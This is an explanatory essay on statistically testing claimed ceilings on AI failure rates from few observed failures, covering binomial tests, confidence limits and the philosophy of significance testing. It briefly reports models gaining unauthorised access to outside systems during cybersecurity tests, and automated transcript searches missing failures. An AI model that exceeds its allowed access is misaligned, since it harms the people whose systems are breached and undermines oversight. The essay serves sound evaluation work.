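# Testing a claimed AI failure rate when few failures are observed

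## A claimed failure rate and the failures that test it

A safety claim states that an AI model's failure rate is at most some ceiling, such as one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations or one unauthorised action in a million tasks. Developers make such claims to show that a model is fit for release, and evaluators check them by running the model many times and counting the failures. When the ceiling is low, evaluators usually see very few. An evaluator may see two failures in a thousand tests when the claim implied there would probably be none, and then have to decide whether they are evidence against the claim. Statisticians have argued for about a century over whether improbable data can count against a hypothesis on their own, or only when another hypothesis explains them better.

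Safety claims take the form of a ceiling on the failure rate because whoever decides on a release needs to know only that the rate is no higher than they can accept. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI registered a prediction about a new model before looking at how it behaved with users. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what the developer intended) would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (roughly 1 in 35,000) or more.

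A ceiling on the failure rate, written p0, allows any rate up to and including p0. The claim "at most 1 in 10,000" is true of a model that fails once in a million uses and of one that fails exactly once in 10,000. Evaluators do their calculations at p0 itself because it is the allowed rate that is hardest to reject. If a test produces more failures than p0 predicts, any lower rate makes that many failures even less likely.

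Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the failure rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, how the inputs were chosen and the rule for scoring the answers, so changing the choice of inputs or the scoring rule can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, therefore does not by itself test a ceiling on the failure rate. It can prove that a failure is possible, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

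### Why tests turn up so few failures

Many failures are now rare enough that a thousand trials will probably show none. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, produced unwanted output in real ChatGPT traffic. They found 63.4 cases of disallowed harassment content and 3.7 of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 replies. At those rates, 1,000 replies would contain on average about 0.6 harassment cases and 0.04 self-harm cases.

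Testing a prompt only once can also miss a rare failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, taking the most probable word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

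More trials would give a more precise estimate, but the number needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Directly measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of runs, according to Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They and Angell and colleagues both avoid this by making failures artificially common and then correcting for the change, but the method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights, which an outside evaluator often lacks. Even a developer with plenty of data cannot measure failures below a certain rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model, and gives its limit as behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

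Those figures are for chat, where a trial is cheap. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, costs far more to test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a shared set of agent tests, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 a run. Harder tasks cost much more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one attempt at PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to replicate a published research paper, costs about $400 with one OpenAI model. Grading the attempt costs another $66 or about $830, depending on the grading model. A set of 1,000 trials would therefore cost about $400,000 to run and either $66,000 or about $830,000 to grade.

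Grading is a bottleneck for people as well. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each. That is only 710 trials per model but 6,390 transcripts in all, many longer than 10,000 words. Nobody reads that many transcripts closely, so evaluators use other models to search for failures, and a search can miss some. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

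### Counting failures

A *trial* is one independent opportunity for the model to fail. Depending on the test, it may be a prompt, a conversation or a whole agent task. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply. The hundred probes count as one trial because they all belong to a single attempt. The *failure count*, k, is the number of failures in n trials. A *grader*, which may be a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as a failure.

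The failure count and the number of trials have to use the same unit. Kaur found a mismatch in Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, so a reader cannot work out how often a single response was harmful.

The standard model of a failure count is the binomial distribution. It assumes that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that the result of one trial has no bearing on any other, an assumption that batches of similar prompts can break. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

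P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ is the chance that k particular trials all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that all the others pass, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail.

For rare failures a simpler formula does nearly as well. The expected number of failures is n times p, usually written λ. When n is large and p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is very close to e^(−λ), and C(n, k) × pᵏ is very close to λᵏ/k!, which gives the Poisson approximation:

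P(k) ≈ λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The number of trials and the failure rate now affect the probabilities only through their product, the expected number of failures. A thousand trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a hundred thousand trials at 1 in 100,000 both have one expected failure, so their probabilities of zero, one or two failures are almost identical.

The approximation makes many published figures easy to check. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) state in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that with 100,000 samples, a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The expected count is three, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 0.05. An expected count of one does not guarantee a failure. A model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day will average one failure a day but produce none on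 about 37% of days.

### Two failures where 0.1 were expected

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that a model fails in at most 1 of every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials, drawn from the kind of use the claim covers, and a reliable grader finds 2 failures. At the highest rate the claim allows, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1, so the evaluator has seen twenty times as many as expected.

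How improbable is that? At the ceiling, the binomial formula gives a 90.5% chance of no failures, a 9.0% chance of one, and a 0.45% chance of exactly two. (The P-value, the figure that a significance test uses, also takes in the chance of three or more.)

The same sum can be done for any other rate. The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability of the observed data under that rate. The data stay fixed at two failures in 1,000 trials, and the rate varies:

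| Failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 trials | Probability of no failures | Probability of exactly 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the claimed ceiling) | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.22% |

The likelihoods in the last column are not the probabilities that each rate is the true one. They need not add up to 100%, and they don't account for how plausible each rate was before the test. The likelihood is highest at 1 in 500, the observed rate, and falls on both sides. Two failures fit a rate of 1 in 100 even worse than they fit the claimed ceiling, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about ten times.

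### Refuting a claim and establishing it

Refuting a safety claim by observing failures and establishing it by observing none are separate tasks, and a test can be adequate for one and useless for the other. The 1,000 trials would have a 90.5% chance of producing no failures if the model failed at the claimed ceiling, and a 36.8% chance if it failed ten times as often. A result with no failures would therefore be consistent with the claim but give it little support.

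Establishing a low upper limit on the failure rate takes far more trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on none of them, the upper limit is still about 1 in 174 at the usual 95% confidence level. A test needs 29,956 trials before a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

Williams and colleagues tried to establish a ceiling with a registered prediction. They sampled about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic and assumed that their audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. At a rate of 0.00286%, a type of misbehaviour would appear about 20 times in such a sample, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With up to ten new types at that rate, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found no new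 type. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times. The direct evidence for that assumption is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit picked up one earlier misbehaviour that was fairly common.

Refuting a claimed failure rate can take much less data than establishing it. A thousand trials are far too few to establish a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, but two failures among them would already be evidence against it. Whether a failure is evidence against safety depends on how many failures would be expected at each rate being compared. For example, if a model fails in either 1% or 0.5% of trials, the probability of exactly one failure in 520 trials is 2.8% at the higher rate and 19.3% at the lower, so that result favours the lower rate.

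Although a single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, no number of failures strictly contradicts the claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, because any count is possible at that rate, however improbable. Testing such a claim therefore requires a further rule for when results that would be improbable if the claim were true justify rejecting it. There are three main proposals.

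*Isolated rejection* means rejecting the safety claim because the failures are improbable enough under it, without naming another rate. *Support-based rejection* means rejecting the claim only if the data are more than a set number of times as probable under some rival rate (a specific failure rate above the ceiling) as under the ceiling. *Comparative assessment* means reporting how strongly the data favour one rate over another, without rejecting either.

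The first proposal descends from the significance tests of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher meant them for situations in which the researcher knows little, and *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) records that he took a significant result as worth noticing and repeating, rather than as a final verdict. E. S. Pearson, who developed the main competing theory with Jerzy Neyman, held in 1938 that the only valid reason to reject a hypothesis is that an alternative explains the observations with greater probability, as quoted in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018). The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a similar rule in *Theories of testing* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1965. His rule is that a hypothesis should be rejected if and only if some rival is much better supported.

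## Testing the claim on its own

The standard way to reject a claimed failure rate on its own is the exact one-sided binomial test. It is exact because it uses the binomial formula rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when failures are rare. It is one-sided because only an excess of failures counts against a claim that the rate is at most some value.

AI agents now run such tests too. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that checks hypotheses about another model's behaviour. The agent writes queries, runs them and reports a P-value, using a one-sided test to show that a rate is above or below a threshold. It has to choose the baseline rate itself, and the instructions suggest "standard expectation or 50%". For a safety claim, the baseline is the maximum failure rate the developer has already stated.

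### From a failure count to a P-value

Before the test, the evaluator fixes the ceiling p0, the number of trials n and a significance level α, which is the largest P-value that will count as grounds for rejection. After the test, they count the failures, k, and calculate the *P-value*, the probability of k or more failures if the true rate equals the ceiling:

P = Σ C(n, j) × p0ʲ × (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

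Subtracting the chance of fewer than k failures from 1 is quicker. For 1,000 trials at a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failures is 0.9048 and the chance of one is 0.0905, so the chance of two or more is 1 − 0.9048 − 0.0905 = 0.0047.

The evaluator rejects the claim if P is at most α, which is usually 5%. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* quotes a 1929 passage in which Fisher described this level as arbitrary but convenient. In the running example, the evaluator would reject the claim after two failures at both the 5% and 1% levels.

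Failure counts are whole numbers, so the test's actual rate of wrongful rejection is often below its stated level. If a model fails at exactly the claimed ceiling, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 trials is 9.5%. That is too high for a 5% test, so the test can reject the claim only after two or more failures. It would then wrongly reject the claim 0.47% of the time. A 1% test of the same claim has the same cut-off, so the two tests always give the same result.

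When the evaluator sees two failures, the test includes the chance of three or more because, with many possible counts, every single count is improbable, even the one the claim predicts best. In a million trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 100, but the chance of exactly 100 is only about 4%. A rule that rejected the claim whenever the observed count had a probability below 5% would reject it even if the count equaled the expected number. The chance of 100 or more is about 51%, which gives no reason to doubt the claim.

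Christensen, in *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes* (2005), defines the P-value differently, as the chance of any result at least as improbable as the one observed. The two definitions agree in the running example because the probabilities fall steadily as the count rises. They differ when the expected count is large. If 100 failures are expected at the ceiling rate and the test produces none, that result is extremely improbable at that rate. But it does not count against the claim of "at most 1 in 10,000", because the claim also allows much lower rates, at which a test with no failures is likely.

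The table gives the P-values for one, two and three failures when the claimed ceiling is 1 in 10,000.

| Failures | In 100 trials | In 1,000 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0047 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.0000002 | 0.00015 | 0.080 |

When the expected number of failures λ = n × p0 is well below one, the P-value for k failures is close to λᵏ/k!, which is easy to calculate by hand. For a single failure, it is roughly λ. One failure therefore gives a P-value of 0.010 in 100 trials and 0.095 in 1,000, because a failure is less likely to occur by chance in fewer trials. In 1,000 trials, a second failure cuts the P-value by a factor of about 20, and a third cuts it by a further factor of about 30. In 10,000 trials, where one failure is expected if the failure rate is p0, even three failures do not reject the claim at the 5% level.

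### Why the ceiling is the hardest case

The claim allows every rate up to 1 in 10,000, but the evaluator only needs to calculate P at 1 in 10,000, where it is largest. To see why, suppose each trial draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model fails whenever the number is below its failure rate p. Lowering p can turn failures into passes but not passes into failures, so it cannot raise the chance of k or more failures. The chance of two or more failures in 1,000 trials is 0.0047 at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 0.0012 at 1 in 20,000 and 0.00005 at 1 in 100,000.

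The evaluator can therefore reject the whole range at once, and the chance of rejecting a true claim is at most α wherever in the range the true rate lies. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, proves the matching guarantee for pass rates. Any agent whose true pass rate is below the required threshold has at most an α chance of wrongly receiving a "pass".

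### The highest claim that the failures reject

An evaluator can also set P at 5% and solve for the ceiling, rather than fix a ceiling and calculate P. The result is the highest ceiling that the test would reject after k failures in n trials. Statisticians call it the one-sided 95% *lower confidence limit* on the failure rate.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n), or about 0.051/n. For two failures, the Poisson approximation gives 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, where λ is the expected number of failures. Solving this numerically gives λ = 0.355. For three failures, λ = 0.818. Dividing λ by n gives the failure rate.

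| Failures | Highest ceiling rejected at the 5% level | The same, for 1,000 trials | Observed rate in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051/n | about 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.355/n | about 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 0.818/n | about 1 in 1,220 | 1 in 333 |

Two failures in 1,000 trials would therefore have rejected both the developer's actual claim and a claim of "at most 1 in 5,000", but not "at most 1 in 2,000". With a single failure, the limit is nearly 20 times lower than the observed rate, so one failure rejects only claims that are very ambitious for the size of the test. One failure rejects a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000" only if the evaluator planned no more than 512 trials. Two failures reject it in a test of up to about 3,550 trials, and three in a test of up to about 8,180.

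Clopper and Pearson published the exact version of this limit in 1934. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives it in the form that statistical software uses, as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. A fraction α of that distribution lies below the limit. With no failures the limit is zero, because a test without failures gives no evidence that any positive ceiling is too low.

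Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculated such limits for a language model that answered one fixed prompt many times. When the randomness of its answers was set to a moderate level, they saw no harmful outputs and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher setting they saw four harmful outputs and the limits jumped, because each new failure moves the limit a long way when there are so few.

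They used two-sided intervals, which split the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit, so a reader who takes the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval is testing at the 2.5% level, not 5%. For two failures in 1,000 trials, this lowers the lower limit on the failure rate from about 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 4,100.

The "95%" means that if evaluators calculated such limits in a long series of sound tests, the limit would be above the true failure rate in at most 5% of them. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this is a property of the series, not of any one interval, so it does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is above 1 in 2,800. Christensen says he has no idea what "confidence" means for a particular interval, and suggests reading the interval as the set of values that the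 test would not reject. That reading is enough for a safety claim, because two failures in 1,000 trials are hard to reconcile with any ceiling below about 1 in 2,800.

### Fisher's reasoning

A P-value is a probability calculated on the assumption that the claim is true, so using it as a reason to think the claim false takes a further argument. Fisher argued that when a hypothesis makes the observations very improbable, either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the hypothesis is not true. In the running example, either the evaluator got a result that would occur at most once in about 214 such tests of a model within the ceiling, or an assumption behind that figure is wrong, and the safety claim is the obvious candidate.

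That much is close to a truism. To reject the claim, the evaluator must also decline to believe that the rare chance occurred. Christensen compares this to a proof by contradiction in which the contradiction is not absolute. Many statisticians dispute this reasoning when nobody has proposed a rate that explains the failures better.

In one special situation, an evaluator can prove that a claimed ceiling on the failure rate is false. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so an evaluator can calculate the exact probability of any complete answer to a given prompt. Nazeri and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the ones they find. The model's true chance of giving a harmful answer to that prompt cannot be lower than this total. If the total exceeded a claimed ceiling for that prompt,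 and the grader had classified the answers correctly, the claim would be false and chance could not explain the result. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings and covers only one prompt at a time. A ceiling on the failure rate across ordinary use concerns a whole population of prompts, and an evaluator with a failure count can test it only with Fisher's weaker argument.

### What a rejection means

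With P = 0.0047, the evaluator may say that the failures are hard to reconcile with the claim. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association similarly says that a P-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. Greenland and colleagues point out that P tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, not only the claimed failure rate, so a small value may mean that the trials were not independent or that the grader made mistakes.

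The P-value of 0.0047 is the probability of two or more failures if the claim is true, not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose an evaluator gives the same 1,000-trial test to 1,000 models, each claimed to fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and rejects the claim after two or more failures. If the claim is true for 990 models and the other ten fail at 1 in 500, on average about five of the 990 and six of the ten will be rejected, so more than four in ten of the rejected claims will be true. If there were 500 models of each kind, fewer than one in a hundred of the rejected claims would be true, although the P-value for two failures would still be 0.0047. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) makes the same point about students who claim to know by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. A student who is guessing gets five cups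 out of five right about 3% of the time, but the share of successful students who have the ability depends on how common the ability is.

The P-value also does not measure how often the model fails. One failure in 100 trials gives a P-value of 0.010. Two failures in 1,000 trials give a smaller P-value, 0.0047, even though the observed failure rate is lower, at 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100. If these results came from two models and the observed rates were close to the true ones, ranking the models by P-value would put them in the wrong order. An evaluator who wants to describe the failure rate should report the number of failures, the number of trials and the confidence limits.

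### Why failing to reject supports nothing

If the evaluator had seen one failure instead of two, P would have been 0.095 and a 5% test would not have rejected the claim, even though the observed rate would have been ten times the claimed ceiling. The same calculation for a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 gives P = 0.63, so the single failure fits the higher rate better than the claimed one. Greenland and colleagues note that a P-value can favour a hypothesis only in relation to others with smaller P-values. If a model's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, about 74% of such tests would produce at most one failure and so would not reject the claim.

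When no failures are observed, P is exactly 1, because zero or more failures are certain whatever the failure rate. This is true even after a single trial. A high P-value therefore doesn't support the claim. If it did, one passed trial would support it as strongly as a million.

Fisher insisted that significance tests can reject hypotheses but can never establish them as certainly true. He was replying to H. J. Buchanan-Wollaston, a fisheries naturalist, who had complained in *Nature* in 1935 that British researchers treated one test as showing both that a hypothesis was false and that its reverse was true. *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints the exchange. Karl Pearson, the father of E. S. Pearson, disagreed about rejection, holding that a statistician can call a hypothesis false only when it gives the observations a probability of zero. But he agreed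 with Fisher that a good fit does not prove a hypothesis true.

A test with no failures can still help distinguish between two possible failure rates, but when failures are rare, the evidence is often weak. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000.

To support a safety claim with a significance test, an evaluator has to reject the opposite hypothesis, that the failure rate is at or above the threshold, because there are too few failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets up its test this way for models graded by an imperfect AI judge. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), do the same for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds their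 policy claims implied. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the P-value of the hypothesis "at least 1 in 10,000" is 0.905, so an evaluator can reject neither the developer's claim nor its opposite.

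## Whether improbable data can refute a claim that has no stated rival

Critics of Fisher's argument accept that two failures in 1,000 trials are improbable if the model fails once in 10,000 conversations. But they deny that this improbability is a reason to reject the safety claim when nobody has proposed a failure rate that would explain the failures better.

### Improbability by itself

A low probability alone cannot refute a claim, because in a large test every possible count has a low probability. In 10 million trials with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, even the most likely count, 1,000 failures, has a probability of 0.013.

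Small tests have the same problem if the evaluator describes the result in enough detail. Suppose the two failures came in the 212th and 707th of the 1,000 conversations. At the claimed ceiling, the probability of failures in only those two conversations is about 1 in 110 million. Even at 1 in 500, the rate that fits the count best, it is about 1 in 1.8 million. A rule that rejected every rate under which the data were improbable would therefore reject every possible rate. Harold Jeffreys, who set out a rival approach to testing in *Theory of Probability* (1939), argued there that because nobody is willing to reject every hypothesis, improbability cannot be the criterion people actually use.

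It is also unclear what counts as a low probability. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* notes that a probability of 1 in 100 is low if there are ten possible results and high if there are a million. If all the results are equally probable, none gives any reason to doubt the hypothesis.

The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to repair the rule without bringing in alternatives. He started from Karl Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. Statements about probability don't easily meet this requirement, because no finite set of results strictly contradicts them. Gillies therefore proposed a "falsifying rule", a convention for when to treat such a statement as refuted. He rejected an older rule, which he traced to d'Alembert and Buffon, that a hypothesis is false if it gives the observed event a low probability. Even the most likely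 result of a million tosses of a fair coin, exactly 500,000 heads, has a probability of only 0.0008.

The rule that Gillies finally proposed applies, roughly, only when the possible results divide into a main body and a tail. The tail must have a low total probability, and each result in it must be much less probable than the most probable result. The running example meets both conditions. Two or more failures have a total probability of 0.47%, and two failures are about 200 times less probable than none. Exactly 1,000 failures in 10 million trials would fall in the main body, so that result would not count against the claim. This answers the objection about improbability, but only by convention. The rule doesn't explain why a result in the tail should change someone's mind about the failure rate.

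### Where the direction comes from

A test with no failures never counts against the claim that a system's failure rate is at or below a given ceiling, however improbable that result would be at the ceiling itself. Suppose the ceiling is 1 failure in 10,000 trials. A system failing at that rate would be expected to fail 10 times in 100,000 trials. Its probability of having no failures is 0.00005, about 40 times lower than its probability of having exactly 20, but only the result of 20 failures would be evidence against the claim.

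Critics infer that an evaluator who adds up the chances of "this many failures or more" already has higher failure rates in mind. Neyman held that if both the test and the alternative are left completely open, someone can always devise a test that gives the opposite verdict, according to a comment on a blog post by the statistician Stephen Senn, *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*. For example, an evaluator could run 10 million trials and reject the claim only if the count is 998, 999 or 1,000. This would wrongly reject a true claim at most 3.8% of the time, so it is a valid 5% test. But it rejects the claim when the failures match the ceiling almost perfectly and accepts it when there are twice as many. A low rate of wrongful rejection is therefore not enough to make a test sensible. (The same is true of e-values, scores that average at most 1 if the claim is true, because someone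 still has to decide which results should score highly.)

Fisher thought that researchers should choose a test without first specifying an alternative hypothesis. Senn finds Fisher's reason in an October 1938 letter to the biologist Chester Bliss. Fisher wrote that Neyman and Pearson's method gives definite results only with the help of mathematical postulates that only extensive experience could justify. Senn takes these postulates to be alternative hypotheses. On his reading, a researcher who picks the most powerful test, the one most likely to reject the hypothesis if a particular rival is true, has to know which rival to use. Someone who knew that would already know more than the experiment was designed to find out. Researchers should instead rely on experience of which tests tend to expose false hypotheses.

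Senn calls this an important criticism but "not entirely fair". No statistician has enough experience to choose every test that way, and he says he uses a mixture of experience and argument himself. He also quotes the statistician L. J. Savage, who suspected that Fisher was thinking about power when he called some tests more "sensitive" than others.

A safety claim sets an upper limit on the failure rate, so an evaluator can work out which results count against it without naming a higher rate. For each possible number of failures, the evaluator finds the highest probability that any rate within the claim gives it. In 100,000 trials, this probability is 100% for no failures (if the model never fails), 12.5% for ten and 0.19% for twenty, and it falls steadily as the count rises. The results that are at least as hard to reconcile with the claim as twenty failures are therefore twenty or more,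 which is the tail that the P-value uses. The same ranking rules out the test that rejects the claim at 1,000 failures and accepts it at 2,000.

If the developer had claimed a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, no failures in 100,000 trials would be strong evidence against the claim. Christensen advises that a one-sided P-value very close to 1 should make us as suspicious of a model as one close to 0. A developer who had carefully measured a rate of 1 in 10,000 would want to know why an evaluator found no failures. The evaluator's prompts may have been easier than the developer's, or the grader may have missed failures. The result would not refute a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000", but the test would need checking.

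The words "at most" imply that any rival rate is higher than 1 in 10,000, but they don't specify one. Without a specific rate, two failures have no definite probability. Their probability is 27% if the rate is 1 in 500 and barely above 0.45% if it is 1 in 9,999. Pearson wanted an alternative that explains the failures, but this test has one only in the weak sense that some rates lie outside the claim.

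### Results that did not occur

Jeffreys also objected to using the tail because it includes results that did not occur. When an evaluator finds two failures, the P-value also includes the chance of three or more. Jeffreys complained that the test can therefore reject a true hypothesis because "it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". If anything, he thought, the absence of those results was evidence for the hypothesis.

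Including counts higher than the one observed adds little to the P-value when there are few failures. In the running example, the observed count of two failures contributes 0.0045 of the P-value of 0.0047, and higher counts contribute only about 0.00015. Higher counts matter far more in large tests. If a model fails 1,060 times in 10 million trials, the P-value at a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.031, and the observed count contributes only 0.002 of it.

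The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies in a blog post, *Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner*, that adding the tail makes a hypothesis harder to reject. The whole tail must be improbable as well as the observed result, so the test does not reject a claim when the count matches it exactly.

Her reply shows that the tail does not produce extra rejections, but a test can still give different verdicts on two hypotheses that assign the observed value the same probability. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* gives an example in which low values count against a hypothesis. Two hypotheses both give the observed value a probability of 0.02, but one gives all lower values a total probability of 0.01 and the other gives them 0.40. The P-values are therefore 0.03 and 0.42, so a 5% test rejects the first hypothesis and keeps the second. Fisher himself conceded that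 treating unobserved values like the observed one was "not very defensible save as an approximation".

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards, quoted in the same work, explained why Fisher kept the tail anyway. Changing the scale on which a measurement such as a length is expressed changes the height of its probability curve at any point, but not the area beyond that point. Without an alternative to compare with, the area was the only measure that did not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Failure counts don't have this problem, since the probability of exactly two failures is the same however the evaluator labels the result.

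An evaluator who objects to using the tail can instead compare the probability of the observed result with that of the most probable result under the same hypothesis, as Jeffreys suggested. On a bell curve, the usual limits of two and three standard errors correspond to ratios of 13.5% and 1.1%. He would have treated the first as a sign of a possible effect and the second as grounds for accepting one. In the running example, the most probable result at the ceiling is no failures. Two failures are 0.5% as probable as that, which is well below the 1.1% limit. One failure is 10% as probable, which is below only the 13.5% limit. Counts this low do not follow a bell curve, so the limits are only a rough guide, but the case against the claim after two failures does not depend on results that did not occur.

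### Rejecting a claim with nothing to put in its place

In a 1926 letter to E. S. Pearson, W. S. Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published his statistical work as "Student", gave an early argument for requiring an alternative hypothesis. He wrote that a test does not prove that a sample failed to come from a given population, even if the chance of such a sample is as low as 0.00001. It can show that if another hypothesis, such as that the sample came from a different population or was not random, would explain the sample with a more reasonable probability, "say .05", people will be much more inclined to think the original hypothesis false. Ziliak (2008) records that by 1937 Gosset was calling statistical significance "nearly valueless" in itself.

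Pearson turned this into the principle that only a better explanation justifies rejecting a claim. Hacking's rule requires a rival that is much better supported, and in *Theories of testing* he gives the common-sense version: "don't reject something unless you've something better".

The running example easily meets Gosset's condition. A failure rate of 1 in 500 gives two failures a probability of 27%, which is 60 times as high as at the ceiling. Whenever the observed failure rate is above the ceiling, it explains the data better than the ceiling does, so the evaluator can always name a better explanation. The disagreement is over how much better it must be. In the test with 1,060 failures in 10 million trials, the P-value is 0.031, so an evaluator using the 5% level would reject the claim. But no constant failure rate makes that count more than about six times as probable as the ceiling does,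 so someone who requires a much better explanation would have good reason not to reject it.

Jeffreys asked whether it was "of the slightest use" to reject a hypothesis without some idea of what to put in its place. An imperfect law may still account for 90% of the variation in the data and be useful for prediction, whereas rejecting it leaves no law. His example was gravitation. Newton's law left a slow disturbance in the positions of Jupiter and Saturn unexplained until Laplace accounted for it a century later, and other discrepancies remained even after Einstein modified the law. Jeffreys said that a modern significance test would have rejected every available law of gravitation at every date in the subject's history. *The Hypothesis-Testing Philosophy of Harold Jeffreys Expressed As a 13-Word Slogan* quotes his view that the test that matters is whether any suggested alternative is likely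 to represent future data better.

Jeffreys's objection is stronger for laws of nature than for safety claims. Astronomers who gave up Newton's law without a replacement would have lost their ability to predict the planets. An evaluator can reject a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, and so withdraw an assurance, without knowing the true rate. The test also provides a lower bound on the rate, because two failures in 1,000 trials reject every ceiling below about 1 in 2,800 at the 5% level. The objection does apply to a developer who has to plan for failures after release. Knowing that the rate is probably above 1 in 2,800 does not tell them whether to prepare for one failure in 1,000 conversations or one in 100.

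In *The Logic of Statistical Inference*, a review of Hacking's book, the statistician George Barnard (1972) objected that there is always a better-supported rival, which is that things had to turn out exactly as they did. In the running example, this rival is that the model was certain to fail in the 212th and 707th conversations and in no others. It gives the data a probability of 1, so by Hacking's rule it would defeat every constant failure rate, including the claimed ceiling and 1 in 500. The rule therefore has to restrict which rivals may compete. Hacking does assume that the true distribution belongs to some known class, and for a failure count the natural class is the set of constant failure rates. The objection fails within that class, but the evaluator then has to assume that the class contains the true distribution.

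Sometimes that assumption itself needs testing. Barnard points to situations in which researchers have only one hypothesis and want to know whether it fits so badly that they should try to think of another. He says Hacking's theory does not deal with these situations satisfactorily, and that Hacking comes close to admitting this near the end of the book.

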